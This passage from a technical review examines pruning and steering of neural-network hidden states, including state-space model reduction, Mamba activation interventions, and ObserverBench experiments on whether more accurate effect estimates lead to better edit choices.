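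LAMBADA is a more informative test. The model must predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context. The researchers scored the states on the same kind of data. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 51.8% with the combined score, to 59.2% with gradients and to 31.2% with random removal. The combined score again did much better than random removal, but the loss of 14 percentage points is far more serious than the one-point rise in perplexity would suggest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, even random removal lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points. Whether the model can do without half of its states therefore depends heavily on the task.

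### What channel-by-channel scores miss

Scoring channels separately ignores how their contributions combine. Suppose ten channels each add 0.1 to an output at every step. Their squared contributions sum to 0.1, but removing all ten changes the output by 1, a squared change of 1. Contributions can also cancel. If two channels contribute +1 and −1, both score highly, but removing them together leaves the output unchanged. A score for directions that mix channels can detect such cases because it uses the correlations between channels.

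Hamadouche and Hussain provide a comparison in their feedforward image classifiers. They rank mixed directions by data activity, by the output's sensitivity, or by a balanced matrix that combines the two:

G_c^½ G_o G_c^½

G_c is the covariance of the hidden state, and G_o is the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the output. In each case, they apply their 99.99% cut and replace the component outside the kept directions with its mean. The first five rows of the table use no retraining. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs; both have ten classes.

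| What remains | MNIST dimensions | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 dimensions | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
| Directions with most activity | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| Directions with most sensitivity | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
| Directions from the balanced matrix | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |
| Single neurons, same layer widths | 277 | 34.50% | 1,339 | 11.40% |
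| Single neurons, then retraining | 277 | 91.75% | 1,339 | 55.22% |

Scoring by sensitivity alone keeps 384 more dimensions on MNIST than scoring by the balanced matrix. Pushing the state along many of the extra directions would change the output, but the images rarely move it that way. Leaving these directions out lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, or 12 of the 2,000 test images, but it raised the network's average prediction error (cross-entropy) by 27%, so the outputs changed more than the accuracy suggests. Dropping rarely excited directions is suitable for compression, but not for predicting the effects of steering. Hamadouche and Hussain warn that their ranks may be too low if the data change.

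With the same number of dimensions per layer, mixed directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy, while single neurons left the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. Mixing may not explain the whole gap, because structured pruning (removing whole neurons) usually ranks neurons by a local importance score, and a worse ranking could also have contributed.

Retraining then raised the pruned CIFAR-10 network from 11.40% to 55.22%, slightly above the original. Removing the neurons had destroyed the network's performance, but the final accuracy alone would make them look irrelevant. Hamadouche and Hussain's main compression result, taken as a test of directions, has the same weakness. They build a new, narrower network with the estimated number of dimensions in each layer and train it from scratch. Its 95.45% accuracy on MNIST supports the chosen widths but not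 the directions, which the new network does not inherit.

### Removing states during training

Chahine and colleagues remove states during training. Their models use linear recurrent units, which are state-space layers whose matrices do not vary with the input, so they can compute each layer's Gramians and Hankel singular values exactly. At a few points early in training, they keep the fewest balanced directions whose singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, put the reduced matrices back into the network and continue training.

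On CIFAR-10, models that shrank from 384 states per layer to about 57 reached 84.4% accuracy, averaged over the best three of five runs. By the same measure, models that started at the smaller size reached 78.2%, and full-sized ones 86.5%. On three of the other five tasks, state size made little difference and shrinking brought no clear advantage. Starting large and shrinking can therefore be a good way to train, but these results do not measure the damage each removal caused, because about 90% of the training came afterwards.

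A separate experiment on digit recognition tests the ranking better. The researchers reduced a one-layer model from 256 states to 32 in four steps during the first tenth of training. In each run, they removed the states with the smallest singular values, the states with the largest, or random states, with ten random seeds for each choice.

| States removed | Accuracy at the removals | After further training |
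|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular values | Small dip, at the last step only | Close to the full model |
| Random | Clear drops | Slightly better than a model trained with 32 states |
| Largest singular values | Severe drops | Never recovered |

All the runs had the same amount of training left to recover, so the differences must come from which states the researchers removed. Accuracy did not recover after they removed the states with the largest values, so those states mattered in a way that later training could not make up for. The good result for the smallest values is more ambiguous, because those states may have been irrelevant or training may have quickly compensated for their loss. The accuracy curves support the first explanation, since they show almost no drop. Pausing training and comparing the outputs just before and after each removal would show which explanation is correct.

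Removing states early in training makes sense only if unimportant states stay unimportant. Chahine and colleagues prove that a training step can change each singular value by no more than a limit that depends on how much the step changes the system. They cannot prove that the order of the values stays the same, but in their runs the order settled within the first few thousand steps.

The number of states a model can lose varies between training runs. In a variant of the method, the researchers removed 10% of the states at a time, trained briefly and stopped once validation accuracy fell by more than 1%. On digit recognition, the final size ranged from 15 to 230 states depending on the random seed, and the run with 15 still reached 96.8% accuracy. Noise in the stopping rule may explain part of this spread, but the spread is still a reason not to treat the state count from one checkpoint as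 a property of the task.

### An influence score without a removal test

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, use control theory to score input tokens instead of states. Let Φ(j, k) be the product of the update matrices that carry the state from step k to a later step j. The influence score of token k is

I(k) = ‖C(k)B(k)‖ + Σ ‖C(j)Φ(j, k)B(k)‖, summed over later steps j

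The score adds up how strongly a change in the token's input vector would affect the layer's current and later outputs. A single backward pass over the sequence computes it for all tokens.

The score can differ from the real effect for two reasons. The formula treats A, B and C as fixed, although in Mamba changing the token also changes them. The algorithm also replaces the matrix entries with their absolute values, so contributions never cancel. If a token raises the output by 1 through one state and lowers it by 1 through another, the real effect is zero but the score is 2.

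Mabrok and Zafari computed the score in three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the sampling temperature, the type of prompt, the type of word, the position of important information and the spelling. Late layers had scores 6 to 11 times as high as early ones. Spelling mistakes in the prompt raised the average score by about 6% in the smallest model and lowered it slightly in the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data, which they interpret as a sign of robustness.

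None of these experiments removed a state or compared the score with a measured change in the output, so the score's accuracy as a predictor remains untested. Retraining could not have hidden any damage, since the researchers changed neither states nor weights. The spelling experiment could easily be turned into a test by measuring how much each mistake changes the model's next-token probabilities and checking whether mistakes in high-scoring tokens change them more.

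### Ablating and amplifying activations in Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, intervened on Mamba's activations. They looked for places where a few directions carry most of the information and limit performance. In a 130-million-parameter model, they chose layer 20 because a statistic of the model's weights spiked sharply there. Within that layer, they selected the activations that varied most over a large collection of text, set them to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

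This procedure selected 668 of 768 "subspaces", which appear to be single coordinates of the layer's 768-dimensional activation vector. The researchers then tried multiplying them by factors from 0.1 to 100. A factor of 5 worked best, followed by 2. They multiplied coordinates by 5 if removing them had lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 if removing them had changed it by less. These interventions involve no retraining.

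The researchers also measured perplexity on prompts about nine kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. Ablating the selected activations raised perplexity for all nine, by between 46% and 475%, with a median of 128%. The paper's headline figure of 394% matches just one of the nine. These results are evidence that the activations are necessary for recalling facts, but only weak evidence that they are special, because the selection covers 87% of the coordinates and removing that much of almost any layer is likely to do harm.

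Amplification improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The researchers tuned it only on general text, not on the benchmarks. They searched for a layer and its coordinates separately in each model, so the result supports the procedure across models but does not show that the models share a subspace. Amplification also does not test whether the selected coordinates are sufficient, because the other coordinates keep their normal activity.

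The gain may also depend little on which coordinates the researchers selected. Multiplying 87% of a layer's activations by 2 or 5 mainly makes the layer's output stronger relative to the signals that bypass it. Amplifying all 768 coordinates, or a random 668, by the same factors would show how much the selection contributes.

The selection rule is also puzzling because the researchers doubled some coordinates whose removal had made no difference or had improved accuracy by up to 2%. To first order, doubling a coordinate's activity and removing it have opposite effects, so if removal helps, doubling should hurt. Both can help if the network's response is strongly curved, if the small gain from removal was noise, or if next-token accuracy and the benchmarks measure different things. The overall improvement could also come entirely from the coordinates that the researchers multiplied by 5.

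Performance is an imperfect measure of relevance. In GPT-2, which Mohan and colleagues used for comparison, ablation lowered perplexity for seven of the nine kinds of fact. The ablated activations affected the output, even though the model did better on those facts without them. A test of output relevance should therefore compare the model's predictions before and after the edit, as well as its task scores.

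## Does better prediction of effects lead to better interventions?

More accurate predictions of the effects of edits lead to better interventions only if they remove errors that affect which edit is chosen. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small, one estimate predicted the average effects of edits 19% more accurately than a simpler one, but the edits chosen with it were 0.1% better, a difference well within the noise.

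That experiment belongs to ObserverBench, a September 2026 benchmark that scores the accuracy of an estimate separately from the results of acting on it. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint and covers only transformers. The preprint's algebra for linear readouts applies to any hidden state that changes only when someone edits it, so it needs to be extended for recurrent networks, whose state also changes at each time step.

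### Forecasting an edit and choosing one

Researchers can use an estimate such as the response matrix R to forecast the effect of a given edit or to choose among several edits. The error of a forecast is the difference between the predicted and measured effects. When they use R to choose an edit, the relevant error is how much worse the chosen edit is than the best one available, which decision theorists call regret.

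Suppose an experimenter wants the edit that raises an output the most and has two estimates of the effects of four edits.

| Edit | True effect | Rough estimate | Refined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The refined estimate has a ninth of the rough estimate's error, but it leads the experimenter to choose B instead of A, the best edit. The rough estimate is too high for every edit, so it still ranks A first. Much of the refined estimate's improvement is on C and D, which the experimenter would not choose with either estimate.

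In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue that a more accurate estimate of an offer's effect doesn't always help a business decide whether to send it to a customer. If the offer would help, a model with a large error still gives the right decision as long as it predicts a positive effect, but a model with a smaller error gives the wrong decision if it predicts a slightly negative effect.

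Accurate predictions limit how bad the chosen edit can be. If every predicted effect is within ε of the true one, the edit with the best predicted effect is at most 2ε worse than the best edit, because the predictions can understate the best edit's effect by at most ε and overstate the chosen edit's by at most ε. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a related bound for linear optimization problems. But ε is the largest error among the candidate edits, which can stay the same while the average error falls.

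### Errors that matter when edits repeat

An estimate can also guide a series of edits. A controller reads the estimated value of a target quantity, edits the state to bring that value closer to a goal, and repeats.

Let the true target be T(h) = w·h + b and the estimate be E(h) = u·h + c, both linear readouts of the hidden state h. Suppose the allowed edits can move the state from its starting point h₀ only by combinations of the columns of a matrix D. The estimate then equals the target at every state the edits can reach if and only if

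E(h₀) = T(h₀) and Dᵀ(u − w) = 0

To prove this, take any coefficients z and compare the readouts at the state h₀ + Dz:

E − T = [E(h₀) − T(h₀)] + (u − w)·Dz

When z = 0, only the bracket remains, so the bracket must be zero. The other term must then be zero for every z, so u − w must be perpendicular to every column of D. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the whole difference is zero for every z.

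With a 192-dimensional state and four allowed directions, the estimate only has to get its starting value and its response to each direction right, which is five numbers in total. The controller will still receive the correct values even if the estimate is badly wrong about how the target responds to pushes in other directions. Such an error matters only if it makes the starting value wrong, so an estimate that works from one starting state may fail from another.

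For a simple controller, we can calculate what an imperfect match costs. Let r be the goal and e(k) = E(h) − r the reported error after k edits. The controller edits along one direction d, each time by −κe(k), where κ sets its strength. Write g_E = u·d for the response that the estimate predicts per unit of editing, and g_T = w·d for the actual response. Each edit multiplies the reported error by p = 1 − κg_E, so

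e(k) = pᵏe(0)

Moving the reported error from e(0) to e(k) takes a total push of (e(k) − e(0))/g_E along d, which changes the true target by g_T times that amount. Let m = T(h₀) − E(h₀) be the starting mismatch. The true error begins at m + e(0), and after k edits it is

true error = m + (1 − g_T/g_E)e(0) + (g_T/g_E)e(k)

No number of edits removes m. The term with e(0) comes from predicting the wrong response. The term with e(k) is the correction still to be made, which shrinks to zero if p is between −1 and 1.

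For example, suppose the expected response is 0.8, the actual response is 0.6, the initial reported error is 1 and there is no starting mismatch. With κ = 1, the errors develop as follows.

| Edits made | Reported error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.256 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 |

The estimated error falls to zero while the true error settles at 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. Changing κ affects how fast this happens but not the final true error, as long as the estimated error still shrinks. Because the estimated error is zero, detecting the problem requires an independent measurement of the target. Even a perfect rank correlation would not rule out the problem.

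Measuring the true response to one trial edit would be enough to fix this example, since it would show that the predicted response needs to be multiplied by 0.75. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, a companion preprint to ObserverBench by the same author, Erramilli (2026) tried this kind of correction on gradient estimates of how components affect a network's output. For the larger of the edits tested, one fitted factor raised the average R² on held-out interventions from 0.818 to 0.960.

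### Control experiments on small transformers

The ObserverBench preprint tests the error formula on 12 small transformers for each type of target. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.952 with the actual final error. Its held-out error was 0.063, compared with 0.302 and 0.367 for two simpler models. The formula is exact when the readouts are linear, there is a single edit direction, and the controller is of the kind described above with no cap on its edits. The close fit therefore suggests that the experiments came near to those conditions, and it is weaker evidence about networks that are far from them.

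*Mechanistic Tomography* reports a case in which better estimates went with better control. Erramilli compared ten estimators in a small model that tracks two hidden Markov processes, using the same controller and the same kind of edit. Across the estimators, estimation error and final target error had a rank correlation of 0.95. In a separate test, the target improved, but the edits increasingly changed a second quantity that they should have left alone, which measuring only the target would not have revealed.

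Improving the estimator without changing the edit direction can make control worse. Another ObserverBench experiment combined two estimators with two edit directions in a small model with a nonlinear transformer block. One estimator and one edit direction were first-order, and the other two also included interactions.

| Estimator | Edit direction | Squared error over the run |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | First-order | 2.63 |
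| First-order | With interactions | 2.38 |
| With interactions | First-order | 3.67 |
| With interactions | With interactions | 1.87 |

Changing both lowered the error by 29%, but changing only the estimator raised it by 39%. In both mixed combinations, the estimator predicted a response of zero or the wrong sign in 10 of 12 training runs. In those runs g_E was not positive, so p was at least 1 and the reported error could not shrink. The mixed combinations therefore don't show which estimator is better on its own, and the 29% reduction should be attributed to the matched pair.

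The direction that best reads a quantity can also differ from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They started from the difference Δμ between the average hidden states of two classes of text, such as true and false answers, and computed a range of directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

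where Σ is the covariance of hidden states within the classes. A small λ favours directions in which each class varies little, which helps a detector separate the classes. A large λ gives almost the plain difference. The researchers compared steering along these directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was not the best one for detection, and it was closer to the plain difference. This is probably because variation within a class makes a direction less useful for detection without making the output less sensitive to changes along it. Choosing a direction by detection accuracy would therefore have given a weaker edit.

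### Choosing heads to remove from GPT-2

ObserverBench also tests estimates used to choose one edit from a list. Its GPT-2 Small experiment uses the same kind of name-choosing task as Makelov and colleagues' work, here with "Bob" as the right answer and "Alice" as the wrong one. Each edit removes several of 13 attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The effect of edit m on prompt i, written Yᵢ(m), is how much the model's score for Bob falls relative to its score for Alice.

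The aim was to find one edit that lowers this lead by a fixed amount t on every prompt. The action loss measures how far the edit misses:

L(m) = average over prompts of |Yᵢ(m) − t|

Each estimate used measurements of 160 edits. It then guided choices from 320 new edits, divided into ten groups of 32, for t = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The table compares an estimate that adds the separate effects of the heads with one that includes interactions between groups of heads.

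| Measurement | Separate effects | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting average effects | 0.486 | 0.395 |
| Chosen edits: distance of average effect from t | 0.491 | 0.350 |
| Chosen edits: loss from variation across prompts | 0.525 | 0.665 |
| Chosen edits: action loss | 1.016 | 1.015 |

The action loss is the sum of the two rows above it. If μ(m) is the average effect of edit m, then

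L(m) = |μ(m) − t| + J(m)

where J(m) is the loss caused by variation that the average hides. Suppose t = 1. An edit that lowers the lead by 1 on every prompt has a loss of 0. An edit that lowers it by 0 on half of the prompts and by 2 on the rest also has an average effect of 1, but its loss is 1.

Including interactions brought the edits' average effects closer to t but made the effects vary more across prompts, and the two changes almost cancelled in the loss. The 95% interval for the reduction in loss runs from −0.087 to 0.100, so the experiment doesn't rule out either a modest gain or a modest harm.

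Choosing edits by their true average effects, rather than predicted ones, still found the best edit in only 3 of 30 cases and gave a loss of 0.927, compared with 0.749 for the best edits. Liu explains that predicting the mean is enough when the loss is linear in the uncertain quantity, but usually not when it is nonlinear. The loss here is nonlinear because it uses an absolute value.

Steering effects also vary in ways that an average doesn't show. Braun's vectors had a positive effect on average, but they had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the style of training prompt.

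### Predicting the loss instead of the effect

The next ObserverBench experiments keep the measured edits and the form of the estimate fixed but train the estimate to predict the action loss. In a first trial on GPT-2, this lowered the loss by 22.6% compared with predicting average effects. But the loss was still 0.833, higher than the 0.750 that making no edit would have given. The candidate list had not included that option.

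A second trial included that option and used 512 new prompts with t = 1. A similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B used three values of t.

| Choice based on | Action loss, GPT-2 Small | Action loss, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average effect | 1.093 | 0.955 |
| Predicted action loss | 0.891 | 0.870 |
| No edit | 1.000 | 1.727 |

Choosing edits by their predicted action loss reduced the actual loss by 18.5% in GPT-2 and 8.9% in Qwen, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. In GPT-2, the chosen edits' average effects were further from t than before (0.397 compared with 0.286), but the loss from variation across prompts fell from 0.807 to 0.494.

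A further control predicts how far the average effect is from t, so it is fitted to the same goal but ignores this variation. Predicting the action loss did better than this control by 15.9% in GPT-2 and 12.6% in Qwen, which suggests that the variation is the source of the gain. More detailed features seemed to matter less. In the first GPT-2 trial, adding pairs of heads to an estimate of the loss gave no reliable improvement.

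The GPT-2 result may be somewhat optimistic, because t = 1 was the only value at which the new estimate did better than both alternatives in the pilot. In a later analysis with t = 0.5, edits chosen using the new estimate were still better than those chosen using the prediction of averages, but they gave a loss 46% higher than no edit did.

The Qwen experiment used a copying task. A prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats one of the letters, and the model should continue with the matching colour. The edits removed combinations of eight attention heads. The three targets were 25%, 50% and 75% of the average effect of removing all eight. Including interactions between heads in the prediction cut the error in predicted average effects from 0.121 to 0.040.

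However, every choice of edit in that experiment used an estimate with interactions, so the results don't show whether the improvement in effect prediction led to better choices in Qwen. Predicting the loss was better than predicting the average, except at the largest target, where there was no clear difference. The experiment also excluded prompts on which the unedited model did not clearly favour the right colour.

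### Where better effect prediction helps

More accurate effect predictions should help most when edits are judged by the same effect that is being predicted. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) gives an example from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The task was to find the combinations of replacements with the largest effects on answer scores among 32 candidates. The selected combinations captured 93.1% of the available effect in a Qwen model and 97.5% in a Gemma model, compared with 84.3% and 93.5% for the baseline.

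Beating random choice shows that a predictor contains useful information, but justifying a more accurate predictor requires comparing it with a simpler one. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) trained a model to predict the effects of removing or replacing components of a small synthetic network. Measuring 56 pairs of components instead of 4 cut the prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate experiment, using such predictions to choose changes reduced regret by 32% compared with choosing at random, but was not significantly better than a simpler policy that used the measured effects directly.

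### What a recurrent version would have to add

In the control loop above, the state changes only when the controller edits it. A recurrent network also updates its state at every step, so the estimate must be right about more directions. In a linear network with update matrix A, an edit along a column of D has moved to the corresponding column of AᵏD after k steps. The estimate and the target must respond equally to all of these directions up to the horizon H:

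(u − w)ᵀAᵏD = 0 for k = 0, 1, …, H

They also have to agree along the trajectory the state would follow without edits. Otherwise the network's own activity can create a mismatch that wasn't there at the start.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the controller can edit only coordinate 2, the target is coordinate 1, and the estimate returns half of coordinate 1. When the controller makes an edit, neither the target nor the estimate changes immediately, so they match along the edited direction. One step later, a unit edit has raised the target by 0.5 but the estimate by only 0.25.

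In a nonlinear network, the chain of Jacobians replaces the powers of A. This could matter a lot in practice, because the correction in Chen and Liu's world model had mostly moved out of its original subspace after one step.

If the controller can measure only the network's outputs, not its hidden state, those outputs must also contain enough information about the target. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) gives the condition for linear systems. Any change to the state that never affects the outputs must leave the target unchanged, but the controller doesn't need to reconstruct the whole state. In the three-coordinate example, two successive outputs are enough to determine coordinate 2, even though coordinate 3 can't be determined from any number of outputs.

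An experiment on a recurrent network could keep the network, controller and allowed edits fixed and vary only the estimate. In some runs, the experimenter would add errors to the estimate along directions that the edits and the network's own activity reach. In other runs, the experimenter would add errors of the same size outside those directions, then check that only the reachable errors worsen control. The action loss would have to cover every output up to the horizon, including quantities that the edit should leave unchanged, and the controller would need the option of making no edit. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test in held-out contexts and on several checkpoints. Liu and Chen's two-disc environment would suit this test because its simulator supplies the correct course for each requested change in velocity.
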